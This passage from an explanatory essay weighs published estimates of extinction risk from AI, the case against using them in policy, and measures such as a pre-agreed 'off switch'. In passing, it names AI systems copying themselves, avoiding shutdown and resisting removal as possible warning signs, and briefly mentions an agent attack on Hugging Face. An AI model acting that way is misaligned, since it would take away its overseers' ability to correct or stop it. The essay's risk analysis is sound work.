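This fits the record, in which forecasters did best when they extended a steady trend by a year or less. Computing power is probably predictable for somewhat longer, because companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them. The order of events is also easier to forecast than their dates. Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and messier fields to lag. Someone could be fairly confident of that order without knowing whether the first acceleration will come in 2027 or 2035.

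A single predicted date for AGI is of little use if it is more than two or three years away. A range is more useful, especially with a list of the observations that would narrow it. The most valuable of these would be regular estimates of how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity. A rise from 9% to 15% per index point would be a sign that progress was about to outpace existing trends.

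AI companies hold most of the data needed for such estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. One of their easier suggestions is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling only the number of researchers would achieve little, millions of AI researchers might not achieve much either until there were more chips for their experiments.

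## What probabilities of extinction are worth

An estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is harder to check than a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which people will eventually be able to compare with what happens. It also rests on more guesses, including what goals the machines would have, whether anyone could stop them and whether they could reach even the most remote villages. Researchers publish such estimates anyway, and newspapers and politicians have quoted them often since September 2026.

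### The estimates side by side

The most thorough attempt to estimate these probabilities was a 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, 2024) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also gives the tournament's figure of 2.1% for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Dividing 0.38% by 2.1% implies a roughly 18% chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone.

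AI Impacts asks researchers about extinction and severe disempowerment together, usually with no time limit. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for December 2024. The means are higher because a minority gave very high answers. A quarter of the 2024 respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* AI Impacts assigns several wordings at random, one of which covers only the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* reports that every version had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. Either respondents expect most of the danger within a century, or many pay little attention to the time limit.

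Individual researchers have given higher figures. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% over the same period was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two estimates from interviews filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers an absurdly high number. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70%, according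 to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

Two other recent sources, a forecasting project and a survey, cover broader outcomes. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of various sizes. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and experts, some of whom declined to give a number.

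| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Extinction alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | Yes |
| AI experts (median) | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | Yes |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | At least 10% of people killed | By 2100 | 2.1% | No |
| AI Impacts survey (median) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | No |
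| AI Impacts survey (median) | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% | No |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | All humans killed | Ten years | Over 10% | Yes |
| Hinton | September 2026 | All humans killed | Ten years | About 10% | Yes |
| Nanda | 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% | Yes |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | Yes |
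| Williams | 2026 | Extinction | Three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | Yes |
| Soares | 2026 | "That we don't have a decade" | Ten years | Over 50% | Unclear |
| AI forecasters | 2026 | About a billion people killed | By 2050 | Under 5% | No |
| Swedish survey | 2026 | Extinction or a comparable loss of control | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% | No |

Unconditional estimates for extinction alone range from 0.38% to about 50%, a factor of 130. The real disagreement is larger than it looks because the estimates cover different periods. If the danger continued at Hubinger's 10% per decade until 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. He may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, but even then his probability of extinction by 2100 can't be below 10%.

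Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies, but they don't attach a percentage to the claim. For someone nearly certain of it, the overall probability of extinction is roughly the probability that somebody builds such a system. Soares could therefore lower his estimate a great deal if a treaty banned superintelligence, while still believing that building it would kill everyone.

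Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a harsher conclusion from the range of predictions. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times, she writes that they are all over the place "because we are clueless". Her examples include a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Many of these predictions must be badly wrong, because they differ so much, but we can't tell which ones from the disagreement alone.

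### The case against using them in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor collected the tournament's figures to argue that governments shouldn't rely on them. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence before acting. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They object to these particular forecasts because no tested method lies behind them. They reissued the essay in 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new foreword saying that they have nothing against forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

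A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extending a trend in deaths, as analysts do with terrorist attacks, but AI has caused too few deaths to establish one. Even if it had caused more, the estimate would apply to today's AI, which hardly anyone expects to kill everyone.

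A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use these to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would darken the sky. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes a similar calculation from 1942, when physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere worked out that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. Nobody can do the same for AI, because the answer depends on inventions, companies and governments as well as physics. The article uses the 1942 case to demand stronger evidence from people who warn about AI. The case could equally support demanding evidence from the people building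 AI, since the physicists did their calculation before they tested the bomb.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work with others who believe it. In parts of the AI safety community, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Many forecasters come from communities that were already worried about extinction. Such selection might have a large effect. In a survey taken before a talk at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average, though the wording and answer format also differed. Unfamiliarity may also raise the public's estimates. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar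 risks and fear new ones.

Averaging many estimates doesn't remove a bias that the estimators share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* posed AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answer matches the median of the 2024 survey, but the models were trained on much the same text, including articles about that question, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

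Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their argument that risk estimates are inflated is one-sided. They leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence of whether 3% is too high. They also wrote that if either group deserved more trust, it was the superforecasters, since trained forecasters tend to predict better than specialists. But the specialists did better on the tournament's four AI questions that had answers by mid-2025.

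### Can a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

A forecaster with no theory and no past cases might still point to a record of accurate forecasts. Competitions measure accuracy with a scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't, and scores nearer zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same 80% forecast then scores 0.04 or 0.64, and lower is better.

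Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could ever use either rule to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. They estimate that F would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

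Those totals are so large because F and G forecast different events. It's like comparing two students who sat different exams, where most of the gap in their marks comes from which questions each of them got. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels. The steps for the logarithmic rule are short:

1. When the true probability *p* is 1% or more, F and G give the same answer and get the same score. Only the questions with *p* below 0.01 can separate them.
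2. On those questions, F gains about 0.01 − *p* over G if the event doesn't happen, and loses ln(0.01/*p*) if it does. At *p* = 0.1%, this means a gain of 0.009 or a loss of 2.3.
3. Weighting these by their chances and averaging over all questions gives F's mean lead per question: ∫₀^0.01 [(0.01 − *p*) − *p* ln(0.01/*p*)] d*p* ≈ 0.01²/2 − 0.01²/4 = 0.000025.
4. The variance of the lead per question is almost exactly ∫₀^0.01 *p* [ln(0.01/*p*)]² d*p* = 0.01²/4 = 0.000025.
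5. After *N* questions, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × *N*, with a standard deviation of √(0.000025 × *N*). A 95% chance of being ahead requires a lead of 1.645 standard deviations, so *N* = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000.

The last step assumes F's total lead follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation here because only about five of the rare events would happen among 108,000 questions. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000. With separate questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's variance of 0.1 replaces 0.000025 in the numerator and the total comes to about 430 million, so their figure has the right order of magnitude for the case they chose. The number of questions needed under the Brier rule falls even more, from their figure of a trillion to about 80,000 on shared questions.

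F and G agree on 99 of every 100 of these questions, so those questions don't help distinguish F from G. An organiser could use fewer questions by asking only about events that F puts below 1%. The contest would then need roughly 1,000 to 1,500 questions. That is many more than the 172 in the 2022 tournament, but somebody could fund it, so a habit of never going below 1% is detectable.

The scoring argument still holds in a narrower form, because smaller probabilities take more questions to test. If an event has a one in 10,000 chance, it takes about 30,000 such events before at least one is 95% likely to happen, so it will be a long time before anyone can distinguish a forecaster who says one in 10,000 from one who says one in a million. More importantly, the contest would consist of ordinary unlikely events, such as a minor party winning an election or a drought in a wet country. Good scores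 on these would show that F doesn't exaggerate that kind of risk, but not that F understands superintelligent machines, and there is no set of human extinctions to test F on. The scoring argument therefore adds little to the argument about reference classes, which was the stronger one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. But suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The answer with the best expected score is the average, about 5%, which is also her honest probability, so the rule hasn't made her exaggerate.

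The average does hide the fact that nearly all of that 5% comes from the possibility that the pessimistic view is right. Bates makes this complaint in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about estimates built from inputs that are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He calculates about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A minister would learn more from "probably 0.01%, possibly 10%" than from "5%".

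### Doing without numbers

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who helped run a follow-up to the tournament, replied to the 2024 essay that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A minister who votes against a law because the danger is "remote" acts as though its probability is below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast, but without a number to compare with others.

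One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports her argument. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, and take it as evidence that numbers communicate badly. But without the number, readers would not have known what Khan meant by "optimistic".

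Numbers also make changes in opinion easier to see. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, while commentators disagreed about whether it would happen. By 11 February 2022 the forecast had risen to 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th.

That forecast could be checked within weeks, which will never be true of extinction forecasts. Showing that a decision implies a probability doesn't make the probability reliable. A minister who votes for the law also implies a probability, perhaps "above 0.1%", and may have no better grounds for it than her opponent has for his. Hickman's point is strongest as a demand for openness. If a policy makes sense only when the risk is above 0.1%, its supporters should say so, and critics can then argue about whether the risk is that high.

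### Why the estimates don't converge

The follow-up that Hickman helped to run took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

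At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.10%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what had moved them. (Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, later presented the study in the journal Risk Analysis.)

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing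 everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans arrived.

Over a thousand years, the gap between the two groups nearly closes. The worried group gave a 40% probability, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about speed. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high.

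The organisers hoped to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected even the answer to this question to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Questions about commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, did worse.

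Arithmetic explains part of this. For any evidence *E*,

P(catastrophe given *E*) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(*E*).

A sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at 0.12% and gives a finding a 10% chance of turning up can't consistently rise above 1.2% when it does. To reach 20%, she would have to see something to which she had given less than a 0.6% chance. The answer to any single question that both groups consider reasonably open therefore can't persuade her, and it would take a series of surprises to do so. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might count as one, although the agents involved ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout.

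One reader of the study suggested that people worried about extinction need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, whereas sceptics can simply point to the past. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough to be an exception. Both points seem right. Assuming that the future will resemble the past works better for most predictions, but it would also have led sceptics to miss most of the real breaks in history.

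The study suggests that an extinction estimate mostly summarizes someone's general view of how the world changes. The judgments behind the estimate, about how fast AI would advance, what aims it would have and how well society would respond, are more useful than the estimate itself because researchers can look for evidence on each.

### Acting on a number nobody can check

The simplest response is to ignore the numbers. Harford suspects that exchanging estimates may be a way of avoiding serious conversations about AI. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would have been useless, because they needed to know whether people would want mainframes at all. Likewise, a government can study how AI might obtain a pathogen without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

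Ignoring the probability estimates is different from ignoring the risk, but some people go from one to the other. A government that does nothing until it has a reliable estimate is assuming that waiting will do little harm. That's reasonable if AI causes visible, limited harm first and leaves time to respond, which is the normal-technology position. If MIRI is right that there may be no recovery from the first serious failure, the government will never get a reliable estimate.

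Other people see the same uncertainty as a reason for governments to be more careful. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), asked them whether the risk could be higher as well as lower than estimated. If nobody can trust an estimate of 3%, the true figure could be 0.01% or 30%. Axios compares the situation to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. Nobody would board those planes while the engineers argued about the exact figure.

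But people can take another plane, and giving up AI for a while has costs of its own. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that having better AI one year sooner would prevent 5% of a year's deaths, so that a year's delay costs 3 million lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

risk of extinction × share of the risk removed × 8.2 billion > 3 million.

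| Risk of extinction | Share that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | More than all of it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | About 10% |
| 3% (AI experts) | About 1.2% |
| 10% (Hinton) | About 0.4% |

The 5% is invented, and a different figure would change every row. The table still shows where the estimate of extinction risk matters. Someone who thinks an extra year of safety research would do any good will probably accept the delay whether the risk is 3% or 10%. A reader of Hanania made a similar point about 2% and 17%. The decision depends on whether the risk is nearer to 0.01% or 1%, which is the range where the superforecasters and the experts disagree and where track records help least.

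If the calculation also counts everyone who might ever be born, it justifies the delay even at a 0.01% risk of extinction, or at a risk a thousand times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. Homeland Security News Wire similarly objects that almost any sacrifice becomes tolerable when weighed against extinction. Leaving out future generations avoids the problem but is hard to justify. It may be better to require some minimum standard of evidence for the risk before using it in the calculation.

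The share removed could also be negative, since a delay might raise the risk if careful companies paused and careless ones didn't. Estimates of extinction risk don't measure this effect. A reader of the 2024 essay noted that climate scientists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Low estimates can also mislead. Suppose the risk is 1% with strict rules and 20% without them. A forecaster who is 90% sure that governments will adopt the rules will estimate the risk at 2.9%. If a parliament took that low estimate as a reason not to adopt the rules, the risk would rise to 20%.

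AI researchers don't base their policy views on a probability alone. In the survey whose median was 10%, Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

That agreement suggests a third approach, choosing policies that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that they should also be useful if it is high. More safety research meets both conditions. So do screening of orders for genetic material and monitoring for new epidemics, which would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone.

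Starting with cheap measures is harder to defend if the risk is high. If such measures together removed a third of the risk, they would cut a 0.38% chance of extinction to about 0.25%, which many people might accept, but a 10% chance only to 6.7%, which hardly anyone would. The approach therefore assumes that governments could still take expensive measures later. They can if AI takes decades to transform the world, but if *AI 2027* is right about next year, governments that wait for the evidence before they begin drafting a treaty will be too late.

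Governments could get some protection against acting too late by building the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher propose. It would cost far less to build than to use, and it would make a later halt possible without committing anyone to one now. It carries a risk, since a government able to stop all advanced AI work could also use that power to keep the technology for itself. But the case for it depends much less than the case for an immediate ban on whether the true figure is 0.38% or 10%. Governments could agree in advance on what would trigger it, such as an independent finding that an AI system had copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal. The sceptics in the 2023 study said this kind of demonstration would change their minds, so the two sides might be able to sign the same agreement while still disagreeing about the odds.
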